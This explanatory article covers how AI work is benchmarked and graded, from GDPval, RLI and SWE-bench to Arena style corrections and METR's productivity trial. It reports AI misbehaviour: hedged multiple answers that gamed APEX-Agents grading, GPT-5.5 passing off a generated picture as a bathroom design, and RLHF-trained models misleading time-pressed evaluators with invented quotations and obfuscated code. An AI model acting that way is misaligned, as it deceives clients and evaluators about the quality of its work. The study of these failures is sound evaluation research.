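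GDPval's graders see two or more unlabelled outputs and rank them, which takes more than an hour per comparison. The blinding is imperfect, since the model Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The main figure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders rated the AI's work at least as good as the human expert's. OpenAI's published results came from only 220 of the 1,320 tasks, or five per occupation, so they can't show much about any single occupation.

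RLI's evaluators also compare the AI's work with a professional's, but they must decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three people judge each project and the majority decides. The researchers rejected detailed checklists because a design could meet every requirement on the list and still look unprofessional. The resulting automation rate gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $10,000 animation, so Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure called autoflation. This is the percentage by which the cost of all the projects would fall if buyers used the cheapest successful method for each:

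autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method ÷ total cost using only people)

Suppose people charge $200 for one project and $1,000 for another, and an AI system succeeds only at the cheaper one, at a cost of $50. The automation rate is 50 per cent. The total cost falls from $1,200 to $1,050, so autoflation is only 12.5 per cent.

### How the scores have risen

| Benchmark | First published best score | Best in February 2026 | Latest best score |
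|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, by mid-2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026, on revised tasks) |

On GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 per cent of comparisons with experts' work and tied 14 per cent, for a combined 74 per cent. That is well above the 57 per cent it would have scored, with the same share of ties, if graders had preferred the model's work and the experts' work equally often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

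The GDPval results for newer models come from organisations that use AI models as graders, and their figures have different meanings. Mercor gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 88.3 per cent, which Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes as an average mark on 213 of the tasks, not a win-or-tie rate. After Mercor added 132 new tasks to the benchmark, the model scored 75.8 per cent on the extended version. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have tuned their models to the public ones.

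Artificial Analysis compares models only with each other, using Elo ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 led in November 2026 with 1,866 points, and the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is fixed at 1,600. On the usual Elo scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, graders should prefer Claude Opus 5.5's work to DeepSeek's about 82 per cent of the time. A buyer can't learn from these ratings how often either model would beat a professional.

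In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 raised the best automation rate on RLI to 16.1 per cent according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, or 15.8 per cent according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had been able to assess only 218 of the 240 projects before the American government restricted access to the model. The higher figure fits 35 successes out of 218, and the lower one fits 38 out of 240, so Fable 5 apparently succeeded on three of the 22 remaining projects. The difference hardly matters, because with so few projects chance alone could account for a rate anywhere between about 12 and 21 per cent.

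The rise from 2.5 per cent came partly from better models and partly from a better set-up. In 2025 agents could spend at most $30 a project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a new set-up with a limit of 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticises the work until the first has fixed it. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent with the same software, so Fable 5's 15.8 per cent is good evidence of a better model, although its larger budget may have helped. Running one of the 2025 models in the new set-up would show how much of the rise from 2.5 per cent came from the set-up.

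If every project had used the full $150, each success would have cost about $950 in computing, more than the average price of the human work. The researchers set the limit high enough that most projects finished below it, so the actual cost was lower. But a buyer would also have to pay somebody to check the deliveries, since only about one in six was acceptable. Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models came out after the July results, and the best current system may well do better.

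APEX-Agents has the most confusing record. Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* reported a score of 49.6 per cent, yet Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* announced a new leader with only 43.5 per cent. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) probably explains the drop. In early July Mercor found that some models were giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer, which raised their chances of including it. Mercor removed those models' scores from the leaderboard.

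In September, Mercor cut the benchmark to 240 tasks, added missing information to the files and stopped giving credit for hedged answers. Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 68.6 per cent. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because clearer tasks had made the benchmark easier overall. The rise to 84.2 per cent by late November is more informative. (Mercor says on one page that the leaderboard ranks models by the average share of checklist items they get right, which would be more lenient, but describes a single pass rate on its methodology page.) Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* gives best scores of 95.3 per cent in consulting, 86.9 per cent in banking and 76.7 per cent in law.

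Artificial Analysis also runs APEX-Agents. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max has the best score on its *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, at 59.1 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 47.1 per cent there, close to the 49.6 per cent it got on Mercor's original tasks. The similar scores suggest that Artificial Analysis still uses those tasks, and that Mercor's revision accounts for much of the gap between 59 and 84 per cent.

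The models have become more consistent too. In January, no model got more than 13.4 per cent of the tasks right in all eight attempts. On the revised tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 56.3 per cent right in all four attempts. Fewer attempts and clearer tasks both make consistency easier, but the improvement is probably too large for those changes to explain fully.

### Why the best scores were 74 and 4 per cent in the same month

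In February 2026, a reader could have concluded from GDPval that AI did professional work better than professionals, and from RLI that it could do almost none of it. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared the three benchmarks for the research organisation Epoch AI, and their review, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, suggests several reasons for the gap.

The most important difference is probably the kind of output. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, and they usually end in a text document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which language models can produce by writing text or code. RLI's projects mostly end in visual or audio work. An agent making an animation has to see whether a character's arm passes through a table, and models were much weaker at this than at text. Scale Labs found that 45.6 per cent of the early failures involved amateurish work, 35.7 per cent incomplete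 work and 17.6 per cent corrupt or unusable files, with some projects failing in more than one way. The few successes included written reports and data retrieval, which are close to GDPval's tasks, as well as simple audio and image work.

The tasks also come from different sources. GDPval's experts wrote theirs for a test, and reviewers refined the wording until another expert could do the task from the prompt and files. RLI's researchers also checked that the briefs were complete, but the projects began as orders from clients who wanted a finished product. Brand and Burnham think this difference makes RLI more realistic, though how much it lowered the scores is less clear.

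The software available to agents put them at a disadvantage on RLI. They worked on Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use less capable substitutes. One scaffold strongly encouraged them to make videos with Google's Veo 3, which often garbled on-screen text, so the score partly measured Veo's weaknesses rather than the agent's.

Lack of time was not the main obstacle for Claude Opus 4.5. Agents originally had one hour for projects that took people 29 hours on average, but the researchers extended the limit and installed more software before testing that model, and it still scored only about 4 per cent.

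Set-up affects GDPval scores too. OpenAI's researchers raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points by making some changes to its scaffold and prompting it to check its documents carefully. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would win roughly 44 per cent of comparisons between them. Astra averaged 24 turns per task, while Sol averaged 45. Astra may have been just as capable but scored lower because it stopped working sooner.

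Finally, the graders answered different questions. A GDPval grader who prefers the AI's report gives it a win, even if a real client would have sent both reports back. An RLI evaluator passes the AI's work only if it is both acceptable and as good as the freelancer's. This makes RLI somewhat stricter, but it can't explain most of the 70-point gap.

### Why longer projects are not harder for AI

RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long the freelancers had taken, the models succeeded at least as often on long projects as on short ones. AI researchers often describe a model by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete reliably. This measure assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, which holds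 fairly well for programming but not for RLI.

One might expect agents to fail more often on longer jobs, because each extra step, like each repeated attempt, adds another chance of failure. If a single mistake ruins the job, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 90 per cent of ten-step jobs but only 37 per cent of hundred-step ones.

That reasoning fails if jobs differ in the skills they require as well as in length. A trained musician can transcribe music quickly, but the agents can't do it well enough even when the piece is short. Digital art can take a person many hours, mostly because drawing by hand is slow, and a model may finish it in minutes. Brand and Burnham looked at RLI's public projects and found that the long hours seemed to come from "a lot of fiddly details". An agent with the necessary skills can work through such details very quickly,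 but lacking even one required skill can ruin a project of any length.

The evidence for this pattern is still limited. Even Fable 5 had only 38 successes, spread across projects of different lengths, so a modest decline could easily have gone unnoticed. The freelancers also estimated their own hours, although their estimates agree fairly well with what they charged. Still, a firm that sees a system complete a 40-hour project can't assume that the system will manage a different job that takes its staff an hour.

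### What even a perfect score would leave open

Every task on these benchmarks begins with one request and ends with one delivery. The system can't ask what the client meant, show a draft or respond to criticism. OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval doesn't capture work in which a model has to build up context or improve through several drafts. It also tested models on versions of the tasks with less context, and the models did worse.

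The briefs took a lot of human work. Reviewers checked each GDPval task five times on average and sent it back for revision between reviews. A manager who delegates to an AI system has to do some of that work, such as deciding what is needed, finding the right files and noticing what the instructions leave out. A win-or-tie rate doesn't include that time. Some GDPval tasks have also become easier over time. About 5 per cent of the public ones are set at a date that has now passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened. One is a forecast of the energy market for the first half of 2025.

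The tasks also don't cover a whole job. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers and found that the core activities of their professions took up 47 per cent of working time. Meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time made up the rest. If an AI system did all the core work instantly and nothing else changed, these professionals could work at most 1.9 times as fast (1/0.53). Brand and Burnham expect systems that score highly to change office work much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking.

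Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder than the Task*, explain what is missing with a distinction between technical and organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is for someone who already has the goal, the information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to get these from other people. A task can have either kind without the other:

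| | Organisationally easy | Organisationally difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Technically easy | Looking up current stock in the company's system | Working out employees' service dates after a merger |
| Technically difficult | Solving an engineering problem from a complete specification | Designing a clinical trial for a new drug |

A service date records when somebody's employment began, and calculating one may need only simple arithmetic. But after a merger, the answer could depend on a staff handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, the company that runs the benefits scheme and people who have since left. These sources may disagree, some of the information may be confidential, and if a deadline is close, it matters whom the employee asks first. A test that gave an AI system all the relevant facts, already organized, would remove nearly everything that makes the task difficult.

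Barres and colleagues list six sources of organisational difficulty. A task may depend on other people's work, on information that others hold or on decisions that only certain people can make. It may also need to be done at a particular time, involve people whose interests conflict, or change while the work is under way. They checked 522 prominent benchmarks and found that only 118 (23 per cent) were described as including any of the six. GDPval and RLI were not among them. Even benchmarks that cover who may make a decision often reduce this to a written policy, and only four of the 522 require information that colleagues hold.

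Two of the four researchers work for Mercor, which stands to gain from demand for new benchmarks. The researchers also used an AI model to read the benchmarks' papers instead of examining the tasks, so their count will miss any organisational difficulty that a paper doesn't describe. Still, the conclusion about GDPval and RLI is hard to dispute, because both give a single agent everything it needs at the start. The finding shows that the best-known benchmarks rarely test organisational work, not that AI systems are bad at it. Coverage is also improving, with 42 of 129 benchmarks published in 2026 claiming at least one of the six sources, compared with one of 49 published before 2023.

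The revised APEX-Agents gives a small indication of how models behave when the brief is incomplete. Mercor put some of the necessary details in emails and other files, and told the models that they might find them there. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did so in only about 15 per cent, although both scored considerably better when they looked. An employee with good analytical skills would have similar trouble if they never read the office email. The test is still much easier than office work, because the messages are already there and the model doesn't have to persuade anyone to reply.

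Handling the firm's invoice for twelve chairs instead of ten is technically easy but could be organisationally difficult. The office manager may have ordered two more by telephone, and only the finance director may have the authority to dispute a bill from that supplier. A bookkeeper would know whom to ask. To test an AI system on this, the firm can leave the telephone call out of the brief, make the office manager available to answer messages, and check whether the system asks before it writes to the supplier.

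## Checking that graders reward good work and not good appearance

Suppose two AI systems each write the firm a monthly summary of disputed invoices. One produces a plain list with the right amounts. The other adds headings, a coloured chart and a confident opening paragraph, but gets two amounts wrong. A manager who has only a minute to read them may well prefer the second. If the firm scores the systems by that preference, it is again measuring how convincing they are.

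Judging work by its polish used to be more reasonable. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) notes that a polished research paper once at least suggested that its author had spent time thinking about the presentation. AI agents now write fluent, professionally formatted text by default, even when the research is weak. Polish doesn't affect an automated grader that just compares two numbers, but such a grader checks only what its programmer thought to check.

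### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and writes its own fix. As Epoch AI explains, the grader then runs tests that failed on the old code and should now pass, and tests that passed on the old code and should still pass.

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of whether the projects would want the changes that pass. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell the maintainers where any particular change came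 from.

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written changes, although all of them were already part of the software. They rated about 85 per cent as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so most of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. METR therefore reports each model's score as a share of the human score. If maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50 per cent. The automated score needs no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

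The maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated ones after the adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 per cent of problems, while the maintainers would have accepted about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after adjustment. The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human changes. Chance alone could put the true acceptance rate for human changes anywhere from about 54 to 80 per cent, so a raw score of 34 per cent could become anything from 43 to 63 per cent after adjustment.

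The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests: the change didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were supposed to catch the first two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that hadn't fixed the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. Poor quality matters much more to people who will maintain the code for years than to someone who needs a script once.

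METR cautions that its study doesn't set a limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected change and resubmit it. Better instructions might fix many of the faults, and newer models might do better even without such instructions. The study is still good evidence that a 60 per cent score doesn't mean a model "solves 60 per cent of real problems".

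The conditions also differed from ordinary reviewing in ways that push the result in both directions. METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI. But some maintainers may have recognised the human changes from their own projects, which would have raised the 68 per cent and made the adjusted AI scores too low. The gap ranged from 18 points for one project to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer did all the reviewing, so individual strictness may explain part of it.

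Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, in which five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, while others accept incomplete solutions. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, and those passes are weak evidence of programming ability. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

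### An AI judge that accepted too much

The obvious remedy for narrow tests is a grader that looks at the whole piece of work, and using an AI model as the grader is much cheaper than using a person. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an agent that opened the AI's and the freelancer's files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until it accepted about 3 per cent of the projects by four earlier models, as human evaluators had. Then they ran it on two newer models.

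| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Those percentages mean that the judge accepted GPT-5.5's work on 43 of the 240 projects and people accepted it on 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. A judge that is too generous to every strong model can still be used to compare them, but it is much less useful to a buyer who wants to know how often a model could replace a freelancer.

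In one of the projects, a client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A designer would normally build a 3D model of the room and render the pictures from it. GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed, untextured 3D model and an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator. A judge can miss that the picture didn't depict the model, and a client who approved the picture would have been approving a bathroom that hadn't been designed.

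To catch the fake, a grader has to open the 3D file in a design program, turn the model around and compare its shapes with the picture. The job itself requires these skills, and today's agents are weakest at operating such programs, so an AI judge tends to lack the same skills as the AI worker. There is no simple test for a bathroom design, whereas anybody can check a locksmith's key by trying it in the door, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof that took months to find.

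Tuning the judge on weaker models probably made matters worse. Those models often failed in obvious ways, such as leaving files missing or corrupt. A stronger model's failures look more like successes, so the judge was no longer strict enough.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader for *GDPval*. It agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. Random grading would produce 50 per cent agreement on OpenAI's scale, so the automated grader was 16 points above chance and the experts were 21 points above it. The grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with experts less often when judging strong OpenAI models, and OpenAI mentions earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that, more generally, AI judges' preferences between models did not correlate with more concrete measures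 of alignment.

### Expert graders and file formats

Human experts are also imperfect graders. When OpenAI asked a second group of experts to regrade tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23 per cent of their ratings. Some of that is disagreement about close cases, but the results by file format suggest that appearance also influences the ratings.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) picked out these figures from OpenAI's charts:

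| Format of the work | Claude Opus 4.1 win rate | GPT-5 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| Excel spreadsheet | 45% | 36% |
| Other formats | 50% | 49% |

Claude also reached 46 per cent on PDFs and 48 per cent on PowerPoint slides. The Decoder thinks neat layout and strong visuals probably impressed the graders even when the content was no better, an advantage that disappears in plain text. Another explanation, from OpenAI, is that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work.

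OpenAI's explanation could account for both models doing badly on plain text, but it doesn't explain as well why their ranking reverses between text and spreadsheets. Both models did the same tasks, so if the mix of occupations were the only cause, the better model on text should usually have been better on spreadsheets too. OpenAI found that Claude excelled at aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 at accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude had the higher overall score, so presentation must have counted for a lot in the grading.

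It is harder to say whether appearance counted for too much. Layout is part of the work in a slide deck. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and a client would be right to send those back. One could test this by giving experts the same content twice, once well laid out and once plainly, and comparing the marks. The published figures don't include such a comparison.

### Training models to win approval

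An easily impressed grader does more harm when developers train a model on the grades. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a language model into a helpful assistant, works roughly like this:

1. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices.
3. They adjust the language model, over many rounds, so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

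If the people in the first step tend to choose confident answers, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly, and the language model will learn to sound confident. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that when a model knows more than the people rating it, they may mark down a correct answer because they can't follow it, or reward a wrong one because it looks convincing.

The best-known experiment on the second problem is now two years old. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared small models before and after this kind of training. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or ten minutes to judge a program. They could run the programs and write their own tests. Training raised the share of outputs they approved by between 6.0 and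 14.3 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators had become much worse at spotting wrong ones:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, reward model built from public votes on chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
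| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics that looked authoritative. Their programs were more tangled, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the programs often passed. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full test set. The untrained model's program was more readable and passed 58.3 per cent of the full set, but it failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

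Other researchers cited this as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training setup was unusual. The software had cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. Under these conditions, the model could only learn to sound right. When they supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

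*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that the missing text is realistic because many companies also cut long inputs and hurried people don't check long documents. The second point has some merit, but a developer who noticed that a model couldn't see most of the passage would surely fix it.

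The critics reran only one of the three experiments, and they did so without human evaluators. The evaluators in the original study did have the passage, and they still approved more wrong answers after the training. So the experiment remains decent evidence that a model trained only to sound right can fool people who are short of time. It is weak evidence that normal training produces such a model, although the critics accept that the incentive exists and mention that it has caused trouble in real products trained on users' reactions.

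*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that training models to change people's political views made the models more persuasive but tended to make their claims less accurate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more persuasive and reliable than human ones, but the advantage of arguing for the truth was clearest among the human advisers.

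Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold the preferences used in such training. Wu secretly swapped some of the participants' choices between texts, and they failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps. In a separate experiment on reward models, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels before the training signal fell by half. The usual accuracy check barely changed, so a developer who relied on it could miss the damage.

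### Leaderboards decided by votes

Public votes also decide some of the best-known chatbot rankings. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, surprised people by ranking near the top. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviewed the model's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. The style might be only appearance, but a refusal is a real failure for the user.

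That August the site's operators introduced a correction in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). In Arena's rankings, as with Elo ratings, the chance of winning depends on the difference between two ratings. The correction adds the difference in style:

log-odds that A beats B = (A's rating − B's rating) + w × (A's style − B's style)

A computer finds the ratings and the weight w that best fit all the votes. If voters usually favour longer answers, w accounts for that preference, and a model no longer gets a higher rating just for writing longer answers. In practice, length, headings, list items and bold text each have their own weight. Arena's ranking has shown these adjusted ratings by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later proposed adding emoji and emotional tone.

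The largest recent test of such corrections, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models, cast on Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Arena. With other features of style held constant, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11 per cent higher odds of winning, which raises an even chance between equally rated models to about 52.6 per cent. Such effects on a single vote are small, but some models use heavy formatting in nearly every answer. The full correction moved 36 of the models by at least ten places. On the live site in July 2026, switching on the site's own correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first.

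The corrected ranking isn't necessarily more accurate than the raw one. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with Epoch AI's broad index of capabilities, and the fully corrected one had a correlation of 0.64. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the correction helped. Better models may write better-organised answers, in which case the correction removes some of the quality along with the formatting. The link between bold text and winning was also much weaker in longer conversations. People might see through formatting after a while, or the users who keep talking might be different to begin with.

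The raw correlation also indicates that votes contain a good deal of information about ability, which counts against dismissing them entirely. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes too far when it argues that these leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users, rather than how it performs in sustained work of real consequence. The same essay cites a more damaging finding by Singh and colleagues that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result, which is like showing the best of twenty recordings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also cites evidence that organised voters could push a model up the ranking.

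Voters' standards change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of voters who rejected both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Yet in 2024 the stronger model in each pair still won about as often as before. As with the Remote Labor Index's automated judge, the models' ranking was much more trustworthy than their absolute marks.

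### Safeguards and what they cost

Blinding, which means hiding who or what produced the work, is the easiest protection against a grader's prejudices about AI, though it doesn't stop a grader from preferring the better-looking document. It takes some clerical work to remove names and make the file formats match. It may fail with graders who know the models well, since OpenAI's outputs often contained em dashes and Claude's often used the first person. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of earlier studies, found that people in general rarely distinguish AI content from human content better than chance, so simple blinding will often be enough to hide the source.

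Asking graders for reasons may make them less likely to favour an answer for its length. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing, gave graders detailed criteria and made them justify every choice. The longer answer won only 51 per cent of the time. Most of the answers were short, though, so the criteria may not fully explain this result. Writing justifications also slows each judgement.

A firm can measure a grader's mistakes by slipping in work of known quality, as METR did with the human-written changes. It should include some bad samples as well as good ones. Suppose a grader accepts a share g of good work and a share b of bad work. If x is the true share of good work, the share the grader accepts will be

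accepted = gx + b(1 − x), so x = (accepted − b) / (g − b)

METR's division by 68 per cent assumes that reviewers never accept a bad change. With 34 per cent of changes accepted, it gives an estimate of 50 per cent. If the reviewers had also accepted 10 per cent of bad changes, the estimate would be (34 − 10) / (68 − 10), or 41 per cent. Skilled people have to spend time preparing the samples, and a few dozen samples give only a rough estimate. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the system makes, because a bookkeeper who catches every misplaced decimal point may still miss an invented order number.

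Opening the files is the best defence against work like the bathroom picture. In a spreadsheet, the grader should click on the total to see whether it is a formula or a typed number. In a report, the grader should look up a few of the sources. These checks require graders who have the right software and can use it, which rules out many of the cheapest ones.

Expert time is usually the largest expense. On average, an expert's first review of a GDPval task took 109 minutes and cost $86, while doing the task took 404 minutes and cost $361. OpenAI collected nine gradings of each model's work on each of 220 tasks. At $86 each, those gradings would cost about $170,000 per model, although repeat reviews of a familiar task are presumably quicker.

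A firm can have people check much less of the work if an automated judge sorts it first. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators could have examined 83 GPT-5.5 projects instead of 240 by checking the 43 that the judge accepted and a random 40 of the other 197. That sample would give only a rough estimate of how much good work the judge had missed, so the saving depends on the judge rejecting little good work.

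The most convincing evidence often comes after the grading is over. A project can check whether a change is still in its code six months later, and how many repairs it needed. By then other people will have altered the code around it, and the model may be out of date. The newest model METR tested was about six months old when the study appeared. The firm with the invoices can get its evidence sooner, because most disputes with suppliers end within weeks. It can count the credits it received and the payments it had to correct, regardless of what anyone thought of the emails.

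## Measuring what people and firms gain from using AI

Suppose the firm buys an AI invoice system, and its records show that invoices took an average of 10 minutes when the bookkeeper used it and 26 minutes when they didn't. The system may have saved no time, despite the 62 per cent difference, because the bookkeeper may have used it only for easy invoices. Out of 100 invoices, 60 might be easy ones that take 10 minutes with or without AI, and 40 might be hard ones that take 30. If the bookkeeper used the system for 50 of the easy invoices, the remaining 10 easy and 40 hard ones would average 26 minutes.

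To find out what the system contributes, the firm has to compare the same kind of work with and without it. The bookkeeper can't choose which invoices go on which side, because people use a tool where they expect it to help. Comparing this year with last year has a similar weakness, since the suppliers and the volume of work may have changed as well. The simplest solution is to toss a coin for each invoice and let the bookkeeper use the system only on heads. Hard invoices are then equally likely to land on either side, and so is everything else that affects the time, including things nobody thought to record. The effect of AI is

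change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so −20 per cent means that the work took a fifth less time. With only a few invoices, chance may still put more of the hard ones on one side, which is why researchers give a range of plausible values with the estimate. The firm should also compare all the heads with all the tails, even if the bookkeeper ignored the system on some of the heads. Leaving those out would let the bookkeeper's choices back in.

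### METR's 2025 trial

METR ran an experiment of this kind on programmers in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The trial had three steps:

1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
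2. The researchers used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task.
3. The developers did the tasks in any order, usually recording their screens, and reported the time they spent, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

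| | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken an hour without AI took the developers about 71 minutes with it, but they believed afterwards that it had taken 48. They misjudged the AI's contribution even though they were fairly good at predicting how long tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

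With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reading what the AI produced. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. As in the expected-time model, checking and redoing the work can take more time than the draft saves.

The finding applies to a narrow setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and AI was tested against an unusually strong baseline of experts who already knew where everything was. AI slowed the developers most on the tasks they knew best, and METR warned that people starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code might well be faster with AI. The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 per cent. The raw times were 34 per cent longer with AI, but random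 assignment had given the AI side slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to 19 per cent.

The programmer Simon Willison suspected that AI tools take much longer to learn than people assume. The trial offers some evidence against this, because developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. But 50 hours is not long to learn a difficult tool, so Willison may still be right.

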